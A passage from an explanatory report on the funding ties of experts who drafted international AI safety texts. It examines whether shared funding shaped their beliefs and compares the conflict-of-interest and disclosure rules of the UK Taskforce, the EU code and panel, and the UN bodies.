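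| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, late 2022 | Taskforce partner | Politico |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, April and May 2023 | Taskforce partner; contributor to the British guide on safety processes | Politico |
| Mila | $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, no date given | Bengio's institute | The Citizens |
| David Krueger | About $2.3 million from several funders, no dates given | Helped plan the Taskforce's research | The Citizens |

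The funder published the OpenAI figure. The others come from journalists and campaigners, although Levine, as quoted by Politico, disputed what the grants imply but not their size.

The five grants that The Citizens listed for Krueger add up to $2.34 million, so Byline Times's total of about $2.3 million is correct. But Byline Times wrote that he "personally received" the money, and The Citizens' list does not show whether the funders paid him or his university research group. Research grants usually pay for students and equipment, so the difference matters when judging his financial interest.

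According to Politico, Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend its grants to the think tank. In September 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company had to consult on changes to its scaling policy. RAND said that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest, that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee" and that funders could not influence its findings.

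The largest sums in Politico's article are two Open Philanthropy grants, totaling $97 million, to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The center mainly advises policymakers in Washington, so the grants have little bearing on the international texts. Adding them to the money for the Taskforce's partners would make the funding behind the summit documents look several times larger than the evidence supports.

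Jaan Tallinn, a former DeepMind investor director who served on the UN advisory body, funded safety work and helped to draft a text. According to The Citizens, his Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Krueger $880,000.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has made research grants. Open Philanthropy contributed to one of the institute's grant rounds partly because it hoped for a larger role in the selection than funders normally have. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel, and an Open Philanthropy employee could request changes to communications. The three main funders were therefore connected, so a project that all three supported would have had less varied backing than its list of donors suggested.

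Donations from AI company employees would be a more direct link than most of these grants, but harder to trace, because private individuals do not normally have to publish what they give.

The record shows shared funding among several of the Taskforce's partners and associates, but not among the roughly 190 people on the five bodies, many of whom were professors or officials nominated by governments. To extend the claim to them, critics would need evidence that a large share of the drafters or their employers received grants before the drafting.

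### Whether shared money produced shared beliefs

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the most direct academic study of the community's beliefs. They examined four practices through which the field recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

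One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads its books and forums, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. She then builds language models at a technology company and keeps up with the AI safety community's papers in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the people who shaped her decisions are also shaping what industry, universities and governments think about AI. By this account, the community gains influence because its members take jobs in many institutions, where no donor has to instruct them.

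This resembles the careers of some drafters, but Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community, not the drafting of any international text. They also chose not to examine parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth, so their study can't show whether safety researchers are more alike than other specialists who share conferences, employers and friends.

In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), Shazeda Ahmed said that she and her co-authors began their study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. She had asked them why the study would matter if the AI safety community dissolved within a year. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt and the fund closed, but the community kept growing. His donations were evidently not essential to its beliefs,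 although other funders remained.

She also described professors who used the fund's money to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester and treated it as just another grant, without looking into the donor's ideology. Other people told her they liked the effective altruism community but disagreed with some of its ideas. So even a critic described people who accepted the money without necessarily sharing the beliefs.

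Funders can also create agreement by choosing people who already agree. Open Philanthropy paid for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in the US Congress and federal agencies. In a 2022 document quoted by Politico, the funder said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but that it also valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that it screened applicants for their beliefs.

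Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Politico documented nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, and Levine would not give a later total. The programme illustrates how a funder could select for beliefs, but because the fellows worked on American policy, it is not evidence that anyone chose the drafters in Brussels or at the UN that way.

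Fear of losing money may also discourage disagreement. Luke Kemp and a co-author published a paper criticising research on existential risk for lacking a rigorous method. In *Democratising Risk*, the co-author wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over the paper, including arguments about whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is evidence that the two researchers had reason to worry, but it doesn't show that a funder punished them. They published anyway, but others with less secure jobs might not have.

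However, experts can share a view because they have seen the same evidence. Someone who tests models for a living may conclude that the dangers are serious without being paid to reach that conclusion. Groups that these funders do not support are also concerned about long-term risk. AlgorithmWatch, a rights group, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes such risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus.

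Experts in AI safety and AI ethics interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that the two fields had different methods but compatible goals, and that the barrier between them was access to knowledge and people. One complaint about a conference meant to bring them together was that "the safety groups have money and presence". If these experts are right, funding affects whose version of a concern gets attention more than it affects who has the concern.

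However, the appeal to shared evidence depends on the quality of that evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. Navaie coded this pilot alone, and with only ten papers, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28 per cent.

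If that result holds in his planned larger sample, agreement among many safety researchers will be weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them may be relying on the same unchecked findings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults.

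In *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, a talk abstract published by ANU RegNet, the speaker argues that the stakes give us decisive reason to assume that researchers who fear superintelligence are broadly correct, and then asks which of them policymakers should defer to when they disagree. This argument gives governments a reason to act on a warning before the evidence is settled, but it does not show that the warning came from independent sources, which critics of the drafters doubt.

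### Whether the shared beliefs favour companies

A company can give sympathetic views more prominence by supporting researchers who sincerely hold them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". The study's interviewees mentioned invitations to advisory boards, endowed professorships, paid relief from teaching and university partnerships. They also pointed out that academics often depend on companies for the computing power needed to study large models.

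This is the most plausible mechanism for the second-channel view of the drafters, because it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. But it comes from interviews about American policy, and Wei and colleagues did not trace this mechanism to an international text.

The study came partly from within the network, since Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had received the Open Philanthropy grants of 2023. This could be a reason to read the findings with care, although the paper hardly protects the network's interests. It recommends independent funding for the AI field, stricter ethics rules and better access for civil society.

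Some interviewees told Wei and colleagues they worried that companies' voluntary measures were setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. ARC Evals had hoped for something similar when it proposed that regulators build on such policies. Many evaluators believe that tests of dangerous capabilities should decide when a developer stops. Here that belief led to a policy format that a company could present as proof of its own responsibility. Wei and colleagues added that this kind of self-regulation is not always harmful.

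The dispute over licensing is a clearer test because the companies disagreed. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a proposal to require licences for advanced AI, after sharing it with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji, who later wrote for the International AI Safety Report, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench them. Levine replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones.

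OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Their companies were the two developers with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, and several of its grantees supported licensing. Because the companies disagreed, neither one's position is enough to explain the grantees' support. None of the main international texts later required licences.

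Wei and colleagues' interviewees also gave little support to the idea that companies want strict rules to shut out rivals. Only three raised the use of AI policy to affect competition, and an economist at an American think tank thought the worry did not apply when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees feared weak rules more than strict ones, so a search for beliefs that favour companies should look for duties that experts left out or made voluntary.

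The lobbying over external testing is the strongest evidence against the claim. The Future of Life Institute is part of this funding network, since Open Philanthropy helped fund its grant round. It lobbied for compulsory external testing, which stayed in the EU code despite opposition from Google and Microsoft, two of the largest developers.

Critics have better examples in the parts of the texts that companies accepted more easily. At Seoul, developers could set their own thresholds, as ARC Evals had proposed. Under the EU code, providers must always assess weapons and loss of control, but they do not have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk in every case. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) argues that speculation about extreme outcomes makes it harder to regulate the harms AI already causes. It calls for attention to move from the worst possible consequences to how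 institutions and societies use AI. Companies that sell ordinary AI products might well prefer that regulators keep focusing on extreme outcomes.

But their review examines the assumptions behind claims of existential risk and does not show how anyone drafted a clause. To attribute the treatment of discrimination to the chairs' own beliefs, a critic would need the chairs' working papers, or an account from someone present at the drafting, showing that the chairs would have made the same choice without the companies' lobbying or the legal argument.

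## Conflict-of-interest and funding disclosure rules for drafters

Journalists and researchers mostly had to search funders' websites and old web pages to find out who had funded the drafters of AI safety texts. Drafters could have answered many of their questions in declarations of interests, which list the jobs, money, shares and affiliations that could bias their work. Some of the bodies behind the texts collected these declarations but seldom promised to publish them. The European Union promised to publish them for its scientific panel on AI, whose members it announced almost 11 months after the EU code came out.

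### Six sets of rules

The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce promised to follow the "normal DSIT conflicts of interest policy" of its parent department, and the government wrote no special rules for it. Recruits had to declare conflicts, but the government did not make clear what would happen if one of them owned shares in an AI company.

The AI Office's call for chairs of the EU code covered direct and indirect interests. Shares in a frontier developer would clearly count, and a philanthropic grant could count as an indirect interest, depending on how officials interpret that term.

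The UN advisory body had the least detailed rules. Its terms of reference, printed in its final report, have no clause on declarations or conflicts of interest, although general UN rules may have applied. Guterres was to balance the membership by gender, age, region and expertise, and members would serve "in their personal capacity", which does not cover their salaries or shares.

The UN scientific panel's written rules are stricter, since its members must disclose interests that could create a conflict. The International AI Safety Report lists contributors' employers, but it is unclear whether its writers also had to declare shares or grants.

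| Body | What people must declare | Shares and grants | Who checks | What the public sees | Result of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Taskforce | Conflicts of interest | Depends on departmental policy | The department | Names and short career summaries | Unclear |
| EU code chairs | Direct and indirect interests related to the code | Shares count; grants may | AI Office | Biographies; declarations if the AI Office chooses | Exclusion if it could affect impartiality |
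| EU scientific panel | Five years of jobs, advice and research support; current investments; family interests | Both count, with a minimum for shares | AI Office and the Commission's research centre | CV and declaration | Rejection or limited duties |
| UN advisory body | Nothing in its terms of reference | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Biographies | Not mentioned |
| UN scientific panel | Financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict | Shares count; grants probably | Unclear | Biographies | Unclear |
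| International AI Safety Report | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Employers | Unclear |

### What members of the EU scientific panel declare

The EU's scientific panel helps the AI Office enforce the AI Act. Its members advise on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them, and a majority can send the office a formal alert about a model. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

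The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban covers only current ties, so someone who had left OpenAI a week before applying would not be barred, though they would have to declare the job. The regulation does not specify whether a confidentiality agreement counts as such a contract, which matters to outside testers who sign one before they see an unreleased model.

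The declaration form is an annex to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Applicants must list the following ties to organisations with an interest in the panel's field:

- employment, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts in the past five years;
- participation in an organisation's decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with a vote, in the same period;
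- research support in the past five years, including grants, fellowships and non-monetary help, whether it went to the applicant or to the applicant's research organisation;
- current investments worth more than €10,000 in one company, or carrying at least 5 per cent of its votes;
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
- expert testimony they gave for an organisation, and posts in which they represented interests or defended an opinion, in the past five years;
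- relevant interests of a spouse, children or parents.

The question on research support covers nonprofit funders as well as businesses, so a grant from a foundation that works on AI would count. Free computing credits from a developer would probably count too, as non-monetary help. Bengio would have had to list any Google grants to Mila that fell within the five years, because the question covers the applicant's institution.

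The form has no column for amounts, so an applicant could name a funder without revealing whether it gave €5,000 or €5 million. The question on investments covers only what the applicant owns now, so shares sold the day before need not appear. Applicants must declare unpaid posts at nonprofits, but the question on employment, read literally, covers paid ones only if the nonprofit has substantial commercial funding. A published CV would normally reveal a nonprofit job anyway, and the last question covers anything else that could undermine the applicant's independence.

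Commission officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict, defined as an interest that may compromise the person's ability to act independently or "be reasonably perceived" to do so. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them out of certain meetings, votes or drafting work. The AI Office also checks public information about applicants, such as their publications, and can dismiss a member who breaks the disclosure rules.

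Article 68 of the AI Act requires public declarations, so the Commission could not drop them without a change in the law. But it publishes each form only while the panel member serves, and takes technical steps to keep the forms out of search results. These limits protect the privacy of members' relatives, who did not apply to join the panel. However, a journalist who looks into the panel's advice after a member has left may not find that member's declaration.

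### The UN panel's donors and its members' interests

Public argument about disclosure at the UN bodies has centred on the scientific panel. When it released its preliminary report in July 2026, the panel named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who also criticised the panel's priorities, objected that it had not disclosed amounts or conditions, or separated money from in-kind support. The panel had also published no declarations of its members' individual interests.

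Tucker and colleagues wrote that this was not evidence of capture. They argued that the panel was asking the public to trust its members as scientists, and that climate scientists had earned such trust only by being transparent. The UN could answer that members do have to disclose their interests to it. This lets officials handle a conflict privately, but it does not help a reader who wants to know whether a member with money in an AI company worked on the passage about that company's products.

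The critics' own article carries similar disclosures. The critics named the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation as supporters of their laboratory, and the editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed a grant to the outlet from the Omidyar Network. Neither disclosure includes a sum. An opinion article has less need to state sums than a panel that advises every government in the world, but the omission shows how far normal practice falls short of what the critics want.

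Tucker and colleagues described three established disclosure practices. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts its experts' individual forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collects individual disclosures in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them. The EU's scientific panel on AI is closest to the medicines agency. The UN panel resembles the IPCC in keeping its members' disclosures private, but it is unclear whether it has a comparable review committee.

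The IPCC's practice offers reasonable support for confidentiality, because a committee that sees the forms can act on them without exposing anyone's finances. But governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which gives outsiders another check on its authors, whatever its drawbacks. No government approves the UN panel's findings, so its members' declarations are a more important safeguard. Tucker and colleagues recommended the strictest of the three models for this panel, along with a standing conflicts committee and rules on when members must withdraw from discussions.

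The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, despite Ukraine's concern about the Russian nominee's ties, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Published declarations of interest would have helped other delegations judge that objection. They might also have confirmed or refuted Byline Times' later allegation about members' ties to donors.

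### The complaint about the EU code's consultants

The declarations for individual experts did not cover the paid contractors who helped the chairs of the EU code. The Commission gave a support contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman.

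Kroet reported their allegation that the two consultancies had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to introduce the AI assistant Copilot in French companies, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belonged to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The reported allegation did not include CEPS.

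The Commission's tender required that contractors "must not be subject to conflicting interests" that could harm their work, and the two groups argued that it should therefore have turned the consultancies down. They also claimed that the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Their complaint was about who won the contract, and neither article mentions a clause that the consultants allegedly changed. The case is therefore evidence of a possible conflict of interest, but not that the conflict influenced the text.

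The closest precedent is the European Commission's 2020 decision to hire BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how banking rules should account for environmental and social goals. BlackRock invests in companies that such rules would affect. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman publishes her inspection report in BlackRock case*, the Commission said its evaluation committee had found no conflict that could harm the contract.

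Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman at the time, concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant", according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. BlackRock's unusually low bid could be seen as an attempt to gain influence over an area that mattered to its clients, and she thought officials should have asked about its motives. But the European Ombudsman (2020) found no maladministration. O'Reilly blamed the rules, which defined conflicts of interest too vaguely and gave officials little help in spotting any beyond a narrow range of employment ties. She asked the Commission to improve its guidelines for policy-related tenders and warned against a "tick box approach" to such contracts, as quoted in Markets Media's *European Commission Criticized for BlackRock Contract*.

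As Marsh and Gillespie (2020) pointed out in Bloomberg's *EU watchdog warns of risks after BlackRock appointed as ESG advisor*, the European Ombudsman had no legal power to make the Commission cancel its contract with BlackRock. The two groups could therefore expect at most a finding and a recommendation, which would probably come too late to affect a code that the Commission published five weeks after they complained. In a later dispute, over a contract to study merger control won by a consultancy with big corporate clients, the Ombudsman recorded that the Commission gave a different defence, saying it had taken measures to reduce the risk. Such measures could have allowed the Commission to keep the AI consultancies while limiting their tasks.

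It is unclear what became of the 2025 complaint. The current Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, described three continuing inquiries into AI when she presented her annual report for that year, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They covered AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and the gaps between the AI Act and the code, including the energy clause. None concerned the consultants, but a complaint she had already closed would not have been listed.

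In September 2026 EU Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry into the Commission's choice of an AI envoy. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* includes an allegation by Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory that the envoy owned AI company stock worth millions of euros. Transparency International EU said the Commission had not answered its letter about the appointment. The envoy did not draft the code, but the allegation is relevant to the drafters because the Commission also decides whether experts' interests are acceptable.

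### One invented drafter under each set of rules

Dr Lind, a hypothetical drafter, left a frontier developer six years ago and still owns €40,000 of its shares. She now works for a nonprofit that tests models for free, including her old employer's. Two years ago her team received €500,000 from a foundation whose main donor has also invested in a developer. The table shows what the public would learn about her if each body followed its published rules and normal practice.

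| Body | Testing job | Old shares | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Taskforce | Yes, in a career summary | No | No |
| EU code chairs | Yes, in her biography | Only if the AI Office published her declaration | Only if she declared it and the AI Office published it |
| EU scientific panel | Yes, in her CV | Yes, though perhaps not the value | Yes, though perhaps not the sum |
| UN advisory body | Yes, in her biography | No | No |
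| UN scientific panel | Yes, in her biography | No, on its practice up to July 2026 | No, on its practice up to July 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, beside her name | Not from the list of contributors | Not from the list of contributors |

Her current job is visible everywhere, but of all her ties it provides the least public information about her finances. Her shares give her a direct stake in a company the text would regulate, but only the EU panel must disclose them. The medicines agency's system would list them on her public form. An IPCC committee would know about them, but the public would not.

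She would not have to list her shares on the EU panel's form if they were worth €9,000, or if she sold them before applying, however much she made from the sale. Her old job is already outside the five-year period, although her CV would probably mention it.

None of the six regimes clearly requires her to report that the foundation's donor had invested in a developer. She would name the foundation on the EU form, and a journalist could then look up where its money came from. This is much better than having to search for the foundation first, which is how outsiders traced most of the grants near the Taskforce.

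The EU panel's remedies would also suit her better as an adviser than as a drafter. If the AI Office asked the panel about her former employer's latest model, officials could give the task to someone else. That would be harder if she were a chair of the EU code, because nearly every safety clause would affect that company. The sensible remedy then would be for her to sell the shares before starting, or for the AI Office to choose another chair.

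### Stricter rules and the shortage of experts

The strongest objection to tougher rules is that governments cannot find enough people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies, their funders or the groups that test for them. Hogarth, who began with one frontier AI researcher in a department of about 1,500 civil servants, described the specialists he was recruiting as "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". Barring anyone who had worked for a developer in the previous five years would have kept Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, off the Taskforce's board. Barring recipients of philanthropic grants would have excluded other people whose knowledge the government needed.

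A ban on current company staff would exclude far fewer experts. Under the EU panel's employment test, the UN panel would lose its two company researchers, and the advisory body would have lost at least three members, including its Google co-chair. But a UN body can consult companies without giving their executives a seat.

Publishing declarations of interest does not bar anyone from serving. It may deter some candidates who do not want their spouse's investments made public, and the number deterred cannot be counted. The Commission nevertheless recruited 60 experts on these terms. Recruitment took almost a year, but checks and the requirement for members from across Europe may explain the delay better than reluctance to disclose. The shortage of experts is therefore a good argument against broad bans on past ties but a weak one against publishing declarations.

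Public disclosure has a drawback for organisations that work closely with developers. If an evaluation nonprofit must list its free access and computing credits, companies may use the list to question its independence when it publishes an unwelcome result. The nonprofit would still be in a better position than if critics discovered the help later.

Companies can also use strict rules against organisations that oppose them. In a case about a tobacco control contract, an umbrella group of tobacco and nicotine manufacturers argued that the European Network for Smoking Prevention had a conflict of interest because it wanted to prevent smoking. The European Ombudsman accepted the Commission's assessment that there was no conflict. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should not be able to exclude an evaluation nonprofit merely because the nonprofit's staff believe that frontier models are dangerous.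 Whether the nonprofit's income from testing creates a conflict would be a separate question.

Critics of the AI safety community often worry more about shared beliefs than about money, and declarations of interest are a poor way to detect shared beliefs. The EU panel's form records some public positions, so a reader could notice that several members had campaigned for the same rule. Officials would then have to decide how many of those members to put on one task. Tucker and colleagues proposed that the UN panel consider balance when assembling its author teams, which would exclude no one. The AI Office could have done the same in 2024 by giving one of the code's 13 posts to someone from an established rights organisation.

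The experts' pay also affects their independence. Unlike the code's unpaid chairs, members of the EU scientific panel are paid when the AI Office asks them to lead or contribute to a task. For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues wanted governments to pool their contributions so that no donor could connect its money with a particular report. They also wanted to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat in the UN's digital office. Both decisions belong to the member states and the UN Secretariat, so the panel cannot make either change alone.
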